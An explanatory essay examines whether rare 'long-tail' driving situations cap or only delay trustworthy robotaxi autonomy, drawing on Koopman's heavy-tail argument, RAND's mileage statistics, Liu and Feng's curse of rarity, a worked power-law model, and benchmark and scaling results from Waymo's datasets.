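# Self-driving cars and the long tail: do rare failures cap trustworthy autonomy or only delay it?

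## What the long tail is, and what would count as a limit on autonomy

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with nobody driving it. Waymo, which runs robotaxis, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). By August 2026 its cars had driven more than 200 million miles on their own, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The long tail is the large set of driving situations that are each rare but together make up a real share of driving. Builders and critics of these cars both see it as an obstacle, but they disagree about whether it puts a lasting limit on how far anyone can trust a car to drive alone or only makes the work take longer.

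### How a robotaxi drives

Classic self-driving software works as a chain of stages. The car first finds its position by comparing sensor data with a stored map. A perception stage then identifies vehicles, people and drivable road, a prediction stage forecasts where the others will move over the next several seconds, and a planning stage chooses a path, which the car follows by steering and braking. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) contrasts this chain with end-to-end learning, in which engineers train a single neural network on huge amounts of recorded driving to turn sensor input directly into steering and acceleration. Tesla's robotaxis work this way, using only cameras as sensors.

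Waymo mixes the two designs. Its cars carry lidar, which uses lasers to measure the shape of the scene; cameras, which read signs and traffic lights; and radar, which tracks speed and works through rain or fog. They also use a map as input. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast network that combines the sensor data for quick reactions and a slower vision-language model, trained on images and text, that interprets unusual scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle ahead is on fire. The lanes past it may be physically clear, but the slower model signals that the car should turn around or take another route. A separate layer checks every proposed path against physics and traffic law.

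### Level 4 and its boundaries

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), in *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Robotaxis are Level 4, meaning the system drives with no human ready to take over, but only within stated conditions. These conditions are its operational design domain (ODD) and can cover places, roads, speeds, weather and time of day. The geofence, the map boundary of the area a robotaxi serves, is one part of the ODD. In Austin, Texas, Waymo started inside a geofence and widened it as it used data to confirm how its cars handled local traffic.

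When a Level 4 car cannot continue safely, the system must bring it to a minimal risk condition, which California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. At Level 3, that duty can fall on a human driver. It is less clear whether a car that stops in a traffic lane has met the duty. A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) proposes that it has only if the road, or a part of the vehicle outside the automated driving system, leaves no alternative. If a driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane is the best any system could do. If a collision with a deer knocks out the sensors, the car may also have to stop in the lane, but the automation has failed because a working system would have reached the shoulder. The proposal seems right, because if any stop sufficed, every system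 able to stop would be Level 4 and there would be no Level 3. Getting to a stop can also cause harm. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi that was pulling over dragged a pedestrian trapped beneath it.

In remote assistance, staff outside the car answer its questions or suggest what it should do. California's rules distinguish remote assistants, who give information or advice, from remote drivers, who steer or brake in real time. Guidance from AVSC (2023), an industry consortium, allows a car to request such help in circumstances its designers did not prepare it for. In an example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a car encounters an unusual arrangement of traffic cones and asks which lane is closed; an agent looks at the camera feeds and replies. In harder cases, the agent proposes a path. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that the car can reject what it receives. Phil Koopman,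 an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, objects to that emphasis. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he argues that the help is essential to safe operation and that calling it optional advice understates its importance.

### Rare and unfamiliar are different things

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, wrote that nobody had rigorously defined the long tail. Engineers usually use the term for the seemingly endless rare, dangerous situations that remain after millions of test miles. Koopman compares the problem to learning about a lottery by buying a million tickets. The sample will almost certainly not include the grand prize, even though it matters more than any other outcome. Severe crashes can be missing from test data for the same reason.

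The share of driving that belongs to the tail depends on the method used to identify it. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), a public dataset of hard driving scenes from Waymo, an automated search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1% of the driving it went through. Human reviewers then discarded about 70% of those miles, leaving 0.03%.

A situation is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the data on which engineers trained and tested a system. This differs from rarity, which depends on how often the situation occurs on the roads. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, formalize this idea. They define a new scene as a "corner case" exactly when *P*(*x*, *y*) ≈ 0, where *x* is what the sensors record, *y* is the correct label, and *P* is the probability distribution defined by the training data. This covers an unknown object in an otherwise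 ordinary street, such as an airplane, and also a change that affects the whole image, such as fog for a system trained only on clear weather. By this definition, a corner case stops being one as soon as engineers add it to the training data.

A rare event can still be in the training data. *Tokenize the World into Object-level Knowledge to Address Long-tail Events* (2024) reports a manual search of nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, which found 14 training scenes in which the car overtakes parked cars through the oncoming lane. The search found no training scene with a three-point turn, so the one in the evaluation set is out-of-distribution.

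Counting scenes in a dataset can also make ordinary conditions look rare. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), which introduces another dataset of hard scenes, classes night driving as long-tail because the recordings it uses as a reference are mostly from daytime.

Self-driving cars can also fail in common situations. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Waymo's cars had trouble getting around school buses, which many people would consider too common to be edge cases, the industry's term for odd situations. How often a situation occurs is therefore a poor guide to whether a car will handle it.

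Unfamiliar combinations of familiar things are a harder case than either rare or common objects. Koopman's example is a stop sign, a pole and a person. If the pole stands in the ground and someone is leaning on it, a car should stop, let the person cross, and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any good training set contains all three items, but the right behaviour depends on how they fit together.

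Koopman also calls any mistake by the car, equipment defects aside, an edge case by definition, because it shows that the car was under-trained on something. This definition is useful to an engineer who doesn't want to excuse any mistake, but less useful for deciding whether rare situations limit autonomy, because it makes every failure a tail failure before anyone has looked at it. Sorting failures by cause avoids this problem.

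### Four causes of a failure

One cause of rare failures is a situation unlike any the system has encountered. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. More data, or better generalisation from existing data, might fix such a failure.

A car can also recognise everything in view but give something the wrong priority. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) compares two scenes in which perception reports similar stretches of free road. One is a highway with a queue in the right lane, where the car can use the space. The other is a street where school has just let out, with the school on one side and a school bus waiting on the other. Children may step out between the parked vehicles, so even the legal speed may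 be too fast. The car has to understand what the bus implies for everything around it, and detecting the bus better would not help with that.

A software update can break something that used to work, which engineers call a regression. Waymo describes a loop in which an automated critic flags poor driving, engineers produce improved behaviour as training data, a simulator tests the result and the new version goes out to the fleet. Each pass changes a model that also handles all other driving. Ullrich and colleagues note that when software consists of separate modules with fixed interfaces, engineers can replace one without re-checking the whole, but that this protection weakens as the modules come to depend on one another. A fully end-to-end network has no such interfaces. Regressions therefore reflect how a company tests its releases more than how unusual road conditions are.

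Finally, a person helping the car can make a mistake. Koopman describes a car that is unsure of a traffic light and asks a remote assistant, who gets the colour wrong. The car cannot be expected to discover the mistake before it enters the junction. But if the car asked too late or never asked, the fault lies with the car, and Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be over-confident in exactly the situations where the car should ask.

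An incident can have two of these causes at once. Outsiders often struggle to tell an unfamiliar scene from a misjudged one, because the companies hold the training data.

### Three claims about where this leads

The ceiling claim is that present methods will never make failures in open conditions rare enough to do without human backup. Koopman made the main argument for it in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a 2018 post on his blog. He argued that if the world holds enough different surprises, a company cannot reach safety by driving, failing and fixing. He has since added that retraining on a known failure sometimes does not fix it. He suspects end-to-end learning is the cause but regards the question as unsettled. His own view is a little weaker than the ceiling claim, because he does not say the problem will never be solved. He thinks an acceptable level of remaining risk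 is "easily a decade away", if anyone can reach it at all, and he expects no solution to the training problem in the foreseeable future. Liu and Feng argue that most driving data contain almost no information about dangerous events, so the amount of data needed grows steeply as the events get rarer. This could explain a ceiling, but they also propose remedies, which puts them closer to the opposite camp.

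The delay claim is that such failures keep falling with more data, computing power and engineering, so full autonomy is late but not blocked. Waymo is its most prominent advocate and has a commercial interest in it. The company says its cycle of flagging, retraining and testing lets it "systematically address the long tail", and that simulation can supply situations its cars don't meet on the road. Waymo (2026) shows its software evading a wrong-way vehicle in a generated scene. But Waymo doesn't claim that larger models will be enough. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that even models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate. Nebot and Berrio Perez are more optimistic about end-to-end learning and cite early operational evidence that it handles the long tail. However, much of that evidence comes from Tesla cars with a human supervisor, so it can't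 be used to determine how often those cars would have crashed without one.

The bounded-domain claim is that trustworthy autonomy is reachable inside a defined domain with some human help, and that the domain can grow. Level 4 service already works on this basis. The claim could hold whether autonomy in open conditions has a ceiling or slowly expands without one. Koopman accepts a version of it, since he sees nothing wrong with remote assistants if companies use them safely. However, a boundary that excludes snow or freeways cannot exclude unexpected events. A geofence around one city would contain all the local oddities he lists, including parking chairs, foot races that close roads, and the "Pittsburgh Left", a local habit of turning left ahead of oncoming traffic. The tail is shorter inside the boundary, but people have to handle the cases that remain.

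A fleet's current failure rate doesn't show whether rare failures will cap trustworthy autonomy or only delay it. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) imagined a fleet that meets one unsafe surprise per million miles and whose makers test it for a billion miles. If the surprises come from 100 kinds of event, each occurring once per 100 million miles, the fleet would meet each kind about ten times in testing, and engineers could, with luck, fix them all. The failure rate before any fixes would be the same if the surprises came from 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. But testing would then reveal about 1% of the kinds, and fixing all of those would improve the rate only to one surprise per 1.01 million miles.

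What happens afterwards can be partly observed. The cleanest record comes from rider-only miles, driven with no human driver or safety monitor aboard. To judge whether failures are rare enough, analysts use a human benchmark, the estimated crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. Liu and Feng estimate that the average American driver has about 1.9 crashes per million miles. Failures that return after a fix show up in software recalls. Companies file these safety-defect notices with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, and usually remedy the defect with an update.

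| What to watch | If the ceiling claim is right | If the delay claim is right | If the bounded-domain claim is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per mile | Fall, then level off too high to remove human backup | Keep falling, in new places as well as old | Low inside the domain, higher for a while after each expansion |
| Failures that return after a fix | Persist, often as variants of the original | Become rarer with each release | Some persist, and companies respond by closing off the condition |
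| Human help per mile | Stops falling well above zero | Heads towards zero | Falls, then settles at a level the service can afford |
| Growth of the domain | Stalls as conditions become more open | Speeds up, because each new place needs less work | Goes in steps, with some conditions left out for years |

None of the four is a clean test. The failure rate can stay flat despite real progress if the fleet has moved to harder streets, and it can fall because the miles got easier. A domain can stop growing because the company lacks money or permits. Recurring failures count against the delay claim for a different reason than the 100,000 surprises do, since they suggest that the methods cannot learn from a failure even after it has occurred. Requests for human help are the easiest measure to misread, because a company can reduce them by making its cars better or by having them guess more often,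 and only the crash record would show which it had done.

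## What the mathematics of rare events implies

Two calculations bear on whether rare failures cap autonomy. One estimates how many miles a fleet must drive to show that it is safe. The other estimates how quickly failures decline as the fleet meets new situations and engineers fix the problems. The two are easy to confuse, but a fleet may be safe long before it has driven enough miles to show it.

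### How many miles it takes to show safety

Suppose a fleet causes deaths independently of one another, at an average rate of λ per mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is then e^(−λ*n*). The highest rate compatible with a record of no deaths, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, that rate is about 3/*n*. A fleet with 100 million miles and no deaths could therefore have a true rate as high as 3 deaths per 100 million miles.

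In 2013, the American traffic death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse. They used the formula *n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(*R*), where *n* is the number of miles, *C* is the confidence level and *R* is the probability of driving one mile without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The same calculation gives much shorter distances for more common events, at 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

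The figure of 275 million miles for deaths is a minimum, because a single death during the test raises it to about 435 million. Even a fleet five times as safe as human drivers would complete 275 million miles without a death only about 55% of the time, and a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would do so only one time in 20.

Showing that self-driving cars are modestly safer than human drivers takes many more miles. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human rate, Kalra and Paddock estimate that a fleet would need to drive about 5 billion miles for an even chance of demonstrating the difference, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. For a 5% improvement, an 80% chance would require 215 billion miles.

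*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), an engineering paper, objects that RAND, the driver-assistance company Mobileye and Volvo all based their estimates on the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the 20% case, in which the fleet would cause about 100 deaths during testing, but it does matter for much safer cars. For an 80% improvement, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 177 million miles, which is less than the 275 million required even with a perfect record.

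The human death rate is also uncertain. Kalra and Paddock point out that it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so the benchmark would change while a fleet spent decades proving itself. The website Driverless Future argues that the right unit is the fatal crash, because one crash can kill several people. By its figures, this raises the required mileage by only about 9%.

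A more serious problem is that the calculation treats λ as constant. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) notes that software updates, which may come weekly, and changes in the surroundings could each invalidate the miles driven before them. If every update reset the count, a fleet updated that often could never finish the test, while if none did, years of good driving by older software could hide a regression. Some of the earlier miles must still count, but we can't tell how many from the mileage alone.

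Engineers don't start from complete ignorance, though. Another message in the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* is from a researcher whose group reworked the RAND problem to calculate how much safe driving adds to people's existing confidence. To see how much the starting point matters, suppose a car is either ten times safer than human drivers or twice as dangerous. After 100 million miles without a death, someone who began with 10% confidence in the safer option should have 47%, and someone who began with 90% should have almost 99%. The researcher concludes that strong claims are still hard to prove this way. The difficulty predates robotaxis, and Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complains that the RAND report cites neither of two aerospace precursors published almost a quarter of a century earlier.

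None of this favours the ceiling claim over the delay claim, because it limits what people can know about a fleet without limiting how well the fleet can drive. But nobody can settle the question with deaths alone until fleets have driven billions of miles. Waymo's roughly 200 million miles are enough to draw some conclusions about injuries and crashes, but barely enough to draw any about deaths.

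### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Koopman's argument concerns the failure rate itself. A formula extends his comparison of two imaginary worlds, one with 100 kinds of unsafe surprise and the other with 100,000. If each kind occurs once every *m* miles on average, the fleet has a chance of e^(−*n*/*m*) of driving *n* miles without meeting a given kind. If engineers fix every kind the fleet meets, the surprise rate after *n* miles falls to that fraction of its starting value.

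With 100 kinds, where *m* is 100 million miles, a billion miles of testing cuts the rate about 22,000-fold. With 100,000 kinds, where *m* is 100 billion miles, even a tenfold cut would take 230 billion miles. So the ceiling in this argument is a very long period in which the rate barely changes, after which it would eventually drop. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, puts a billion miles at about 25 round trips on every road in the world, so no company could expect to reach that drop by test driving.

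*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a geometric reason why there are so many kinds of rare event. A driving scene varies along many dimensions, and the number of combinations multiplies with each one. Thirty features that can each be present or absent give more than a billion combinations. The post concludes that patching one rare problem won't fix the others, so repeated patching will never bring the failure rate close to zero. A commenter replies that real tails end somewhere, since an insurer's losses, for example, can't exceed the value of everything it covers. But a limit on how bad a single event can be doesn't limit how many kinds of event there are, and a finite tail could still contain 100,000 kinds.

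*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* recommends that engineers get past the cycle of driving, failing and fixing by generalising from recorded driving to whole classes of unusual situation. It also asks for cars that can detect that something surprising is happening and stay safe anyway. Someone could accept all of this and still hold that rare failures only delay trustworthy autonomy, provided that generalisation works.

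### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng think the long tail is the wrong thing to argue about. In the 2024 version of their paper, they write that the shape of the distribution "is not essential". The difficulty, which they call the curse of rarity, comes from the combination of rare dangerous events and an environment with a huge number of variables.

Their proof concerns how engineers train such networks. At each step, a program takes a batch of examples and works out how small changes to the network's parameters would alter its score on each one. It averages the results to estimate the gradient, then adjusts the parameters accordingly. Suppose only a share ρ of the examples carries any information about safety. The rest add noise to the estimate but contribute nothing to the true gradient. Under some simplifying assumptions, the variance of the ordinary estimate is at least 1/ρ times that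 of an estimate that counts only the safety-critical examples. If one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large.

Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential, but they define rarity as the base-10 logarithm of 1/ρ, so an event ten times rarer gives ten times the variance. They stress in their 2022 preprint that the signal shrinks as well. Under their assumptions, the two effects together mean that when dangerous events become ten times rarer, ordinary training needs about a hundred times as much data to keep the same relative accuracy. Training that counts only the critical moments needs ten times as much, because the fleet still has to drive until it finds them.

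The result assumes that ordinary and critical examples are about equally noisy. Liu and Feng say that this holds best at the start of training, when the network's parameters are still random. A mature network already handles ordinary driving well, so ordinary examples probably add less noise to its training. If so, the theorem applies less to a company improving its hundredth release than to one training a network from scratch.

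Even without the theorem, each improvement makes the next one harder, because a safer car produces fewer dangerous moments to learn from. Liu and Feng report that methods for training on unbalanced data work at ratios of up to about a thousand common examples to one rare one, while safety-critical perception often involves ratios above a million to one.

Liu and Feng's remedies show how much of the curse of rarity depends on engineers' methods. Engineers can train on selected events, but crashes alone aren't enough, because the network also has to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing. Selection removes most of the noise, but engineers still have to find the events. Simulation can make that easier, although Koopman warns in his slides that it "only tests things you have thought of". Liu and Feng also suggest reducing the number of dangerous moments by driving defensively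 or adding roadside sensors, and they propose building systems that generalise better. People typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours, which shows that a learner with enough background knowledge doesn't need millions of miles.

### A worked example

All surprises are equally rare in Koopman's worlds, but real situations range from the everyday to the nearly unique. A simple model shows how quickly unfamiliar situations disappear. Types of situation are ranked from most to least common, and the frequency of the *k*-th type is proportional to *k*^(−*s*), where *s* is greater than 1. A larger *s* means the tail thins faster. At *s* = 2 the tenth type is 100 times rarer than the most common, and at *s* = 1.1 it is only about 13 times rarer.

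After *n* encounters, the fleet has probably met every type more frequent than about 1/*n* and missed most of the rarer ones. The boundary between the two groups lies at a rank proportional to *n*^(1/*s*). Types beyond any rank *K* together make up a share of driving proportional to *K*^(1−*s*). Setting *K* to the boundary rank shows that the share of driving made up of types the fleet has never met falls roughly as *n*^(−(1−1/*s*)).

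| *s* | Effect of ten times the miles on the unfamiliar share | Extra driving needed to cut the share tenfold | Encounters that are new after a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Falls 1.2-fold | 100 billion times as much | 1 in 6 |
| 1.5 | Falls 2.2-fold | 1,000 times as much | 1 in 1,100 |
| 2 | Falls 3.2-fold | 100 times as much | 1 in 46,000 |
| 3 | Falls 4.6-fold | 32 times as much | 1 in 2.4 million |

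For every *s* above 1, the unfamiliar share keeps falling towards zero, so strictly speaking this model has no ceiling. But the fall can be slow. If a fleet doubled its total mileage every year, the unfamiliar share would halve every two years at *s* = 2 and every 11 years at *s* = 1.1. The faster case easily fits the claim that rare failures only delay trustworthy autonomy. In the slower case, the delay is so long that it is a ceiling for practical purposes.

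The model also explains why a growing fleet can look worse while it gets better. The total number of types the fleet has met grows as *n*^(1/*s*). With ten times the miles, the fleet has about 3.2 times as many first encounters at *s* = 2 and about eight times as many at *s* = 1.1, even though each new mile is less likely to contain one. Koopman attributes the recent rise in concern about edge cases to this kind of growth, as more cars drive more miles in more cities. Both camps should expect a rising number of strange incidents in the news.

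The top row of the table can't describe cars that fail whenever they meet something new. After a billion encounters, such a car would still fail in one encounter out of six, too often to cross a town. If the tail is as flat as in that row, the cars must already handle most of the situations they have never seen.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, experience with one type of event doesn't help with another, but human drivers can use their experience to handle situations they haven't met before. Koopman, for example, once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and slowed because something looked odd. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he couldn't see, and driving between the two would have snagged the leash.

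A system that handles 99% of new types of event the first time it meets them fails a hundred times less often than the model predicts. To get the same improvement from extra driving alone, a fleet would need 10,000 times the miles at *s* = 2, and 10^22 times the miles at *s* = 1.1. Generalisation therefore helps most when the tail is flattest, which is also when the claim that rare failures cap trustworthy autonomy is strongest.

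A fixed ability to generalise lowers the whole curve without making it steeper, so a company whose ability stopped improving at 99% would then progress as slowly as before. The claim that rare failures only delay trustworthy autonomy is strongest if generalisation improves with more data or larger models, because that gain adds to the gain from new miles. The mathematics can't establish whether it will improve enough. Ullrich and colleagues see promise in techniques that let a network handle a task after few or no examples, but they judge that human drivers are still better at combining all the relevant information. Koopman expects artificially generated training data to help with new combinations of familiar things, but bets that it won't be sufficient.

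The model also fixes the list of types, while new ones keep appearing on real streets. Suppose a type of situation lasts ten years on average before another replaces it. Driving from much longer ago then teaches the fleet little about current streets, so if the fleet stays the same size, the unfamiliar share falls only to a floor. This is the most natural way to get a true cap on autonomy. The floor depends, though, on how much the fleet drives in those ten years. At *s* = 2, a fleet four times as large has a floor half as high, so a growing company can keep lowering it. But no amount of driving prepares a fleet for events that happen only once, so in those the car has to generalise, stop safely or ask a person.

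Koopman warns that fixes can fail too. If a fix works only half the time, the fleet has as many failures left as one that has driven half as far, which at *s* = 2 is 1.4 times as many as if every fix worked. This delays progress but doesn't cap it. A ceiling would require something worse, such as failure types that no retraining can fix, or updates that break old behaviour as fast as they add new.

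Many unfamiliar situations do no harm. Schmidt and colleagues' comparison of corner cases includes an older classification that separates unseen scenarios with a high potential for collision from unseen ones with no added risk. It also has a class for scenarios that were in the training data and are still dangerous, so familiarity doesn't guarantee safety either. The standard ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise without any part breaking, makes a similar division. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety Assurance* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) explains that the standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know of them and whether they are safe. Scenarios that are both unknown and unsafe matter most here, and they may be a small part of the tail.

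If a fleet has one encounter per mile and a billion miles of experience, at *s* = 2 it meets a new type of situation every 46,000 miles. Human drivers have one death every 92 million miles. To match them, no more than about one first encounter in 2,000 could end in a death, even if the fleet never killed anyone in a familiar situation. That seems achievable for a cautious car. At *s* = 1.1 the limit would be about one in 16 million, which allows almost no fatal errors in situations the car has never seen.

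If harmless types of surprise are scattered evenly through the tail, they lower the death rate without changing how fast it falls. This supports the claim that rare failures only delay trustworthy autonomy, because the death rate may become acceptable while surprises are still frequent. If the rarest types are also the most dangerous, risk falls more slowly than the frequency of surprises. At *s* = 2, if average harm rises with the square root of a type's rank, ten times the miles cuts the harm from new types 1.8-fold, compared with 3.2-fold if harm doesn't depend on rank. Koopman's lottery comparison suggests that he expects something like the second case.

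### Evidence on the shape of the real tail

The argument therefore depends heavily on *s*, but its main statements don't give a value for it. Koopman's 2018 slide on the distribution of real-world events has a heading that ends with a question mark. His 2026 article includes no measurement either, and he writes only that the distribution "might be so heavy-tail" that catching enough rare events is impractical. The long-tailed curve in Liu and Feng's preprint, which plots development cost against how often events occur, is an illustration. Waymo's search for hard scenes kept 0.03% of the driving it examined, but that is one share at one threshold, and estimating a slope requires at least two.

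Liu and Feng are right that a dangerous event is hard to learn from, whatever the shape of the distribution around it. But the shape determines how much each additional mile helps, which is where the ceiling and delay claims differ.

A robotaxi company could use its own logs to estimate both the share of its driving that is still unfamiliar and the tail exponent *s*. The unfamiliar share is roughly the number of types the fleet has met exactly once, divided by the number of encounters. The growth in the number of distinct types would give *s*. If ten times the miles brought 3.2 times as many types, *s* would be about 2, and if it brought eight times as many, *s* would be about 1.1. The company would have to fix its list of types in advance, because a finer list, such as one that separates cyclists carrying ladders from other cyclists, makes the tail flatter.

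## Laboratory evidence on whether more data and larger models reduce rare failures

The mathematics does not settle whether a car gets better at handling situations it has never encountered as its makers add data and enlarge its models. Researchers can test this off the road by training models of different sizes, scoring them on unusual scenes, and having them drive in simulation.

### Waymo's scaling study

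The prediction error of a language model falls along a smooth curve as its size, its training data and the computing used to train it grow together. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues tested whether the same holds for driving. They trained 84 models, with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours (5.6 million miles) of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. Each model received five seconds of a scene, already reduced to road lines, traffic lights and the positions of road users. It then had to predict how eight of the road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

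The error fitted the formula *L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *L*∞, where *C* is the amount of computing, *b* is negative, and *L*∞ is a floor that no amount of computing removes. A curve without the floor fitted clearly worse. Even a perfect model would have a floor, because nobody can know exactly when a pedestrian will step off the kerb, so the floor doesn't by itself show that autonomy has a ceiling. Baniodeh and colleagues can't tell how much of the floor comes from this unpredictability. They suspect that most of it reflects the limited dataset, overlap between training examples, and the simplified description of each scene.

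With ten times the computing, the most efficient choice was a model about 4.3 times larger, trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best models were around 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing, so driving seems to need far more data for each parameter. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest this is partly because most recorded driving is uneventful, such as going straight, so a model needs a lot of it to learn less common manoeuvres. Liu and Feng's curse of rarity implies something similar.

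Baniodeh and colleagues then tested the models in closed loop, meaning that the car acts on its plan and the scene changes in response. They briefly retrained each model to plan for a Waymo car and ran it through 30-second simulated scenes, selected to be interesting and varied. The number of failed scenes fell along the same kind of curve as computing grew, again with a floor. Earlier studies had often found that better scores on open-loop tests, which only compare a plan with a recording, don't lead to better closed-loop driving. Baniodeh and colleagues point out that those studies compared models with different designs, whereas theirs changed only the scale.

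Besides crashes, the test counted a scene as failed if the car got much further than the human driver had, or much less far. A car would therefore fail for safely waiting much longer than the human, so some of the floor may reflect harmless differences in driving. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that the range of computing they tested, a little over a hundredfold, is too narrow to establish a law for driving performance.

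For rare failures, the larger problem is the data, because at Liu and Feng's rate of 1.9 crashes per million miles, the average American driver would have about 11 crashes in 5.6 million miles. The study also reports one failure count for all its simulated scenes, so it can't show whether performance in the rarest scenes improved as fast as in the rest. It supports the delay claim for driving in general but provides little evidence about the tail.

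### From written rules to models that reason

Engineers wrote many of the driving rules in older self-driving software by hand. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that no set of written rules could cover the long tail. In 2024, Tesla replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single neural network.

Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two stages in training a driving network. In the first, it learns to copy good human drivers. This produces natural driving in common situations, but the network is weak where examples are sparse or people react inconsistently. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the network tries out actions and receives a reward for keeping safe margins, driving smoothly and needing few interventions. The practice cases come from unusual situations the fleet has encountered and from simulation. Nebot and Berrio Perez think this stage can make a network safer than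 the people it copied, because it is no longer trained to match what they did. They add that badly designed rewards, unrealistic simulation and limited computing could prevent this.

Vision-language-action models add general knowledge to what a model learns from driving data. Developers start with a network trained on vast amounts of images and text, and teach it to write a short explanation of the scene before it chooses a path. A model's driving data may contain no mattress on a freeway, but its general training data will have included many mattresses. Proponents claim that reasoning from such knowledge can handle cases that no driving data covers. *WOD-E2E* offers some support. Adding driving data from other sources clearly helped the models that reason in words, but only slightly helped diffusion models, which build a path by gradually refining random noise. The models also differed in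 their training methods and in which datasets were added, so reasoning may not explain the difference in improvement.

### Scores on Waymo's rare scenes

WOD-E2E contains 4,021 short clips. Waymo released 2,037 for training and 479 for validation, and kept the outcomes of the other 1,505 hidden for testing. To find the clips, Waymo sorted recordings into 11 categories, including construction, cyclists and debris, by applying rules to software-generated labels. For one category, "Spotlight", people chose hard scenes by hand after Google's Gemini model had searched the recordings for unusual objects.

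Human raters found the moment each unusual event became visible, then graded three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10. They took off two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. A path needs at least 6 to count as safe and feasible. A model's plan gets the same grade as a rated path if it stays close to that path. The grade falls as the plan strays, but never below 4, even if the model turns right where all three rated paths turn left. Earlier benchmarks measured the average distance between a model's path and the one the human drove. Across 19 entries, Waymo found only a mild correlation between that distance and the rater score.

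The best entry described in the 2025 paper scored 7.99. *DriveMA* (2026) reported 8.08 for a vision-language-action model, and two later papers reported slightly higher scores. The strongest result for the reasoning claim comes from *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026), which reported 8.135 with a reasoning model called Alpamayo 1.5. The model had learned to drive on a different vehicle with different cameras. Seo and Joa left it unchanged and added fixed conversions for Waymo's cameras and car, plus a small controller that sets how strongly the written reasoning influences the path. They trained the controller on 120 of Waymo's validation scenes.

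They also measured what the reasoning contributed, by letting the model drive 300 simulated scenes of ten seconds each.

| Weight given to the reasoning | Scenes passed, of 300 | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 243 | 21 |
| Half | 254 | 10 |
| Full, as the model normally runs | 252 | 13 |
| Set by the controller | 262 | 7 |

The model passed 81% of the scenes with its reasoning removed, so most of its driving ability didn't depend on the written explanation. The differences in scenes passed are small, and if the runs were independent, chance alone would often produce a gap of nine or ten scenes. Using the same scenes in each run makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but Seo and Joa ran each setting only once. The fall in collisions from 21 to 7 is harder to explain by chance.

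In the open-loop test, however, which used 358 other scenes, the model's plans were 3.3% closer to the recorded drive without the reasoning than with it at full strength. Seo and Joa show an example in which the explanation called for a lane change that wasn't possible in the scene, and the unmodified model followed it off the recorded path. They also cite earlier work in which fewer than half of one driving model's explanations matched the scene. The reasoning helps on balance only when a mechanism limits its influence when it is wrong, and that mechanism also needs training.

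The best result against the claim comes from *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model that nearly matches Seo and Joa's without using language. It started as a small general-purpose image network and was trained only on recorded driving and the raters' scores. The model proposes 64 paths, processes in detail the parts of the camera images that each path would cross, and uses that detail to correct and rank the paths. It scored 8.110 on the same 1,505 test clips, above every vision-language-action model in its comparison, which didn't include Seo and Joa's. Close attention to random parts of the image made its plans worse, and attention to every part at once worked less well than attention along each path. In these scenes, much of the difficulty seems to be detecting the relevant detail, such as a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, and a planner can get better at that without any knowledge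 of the wider world.

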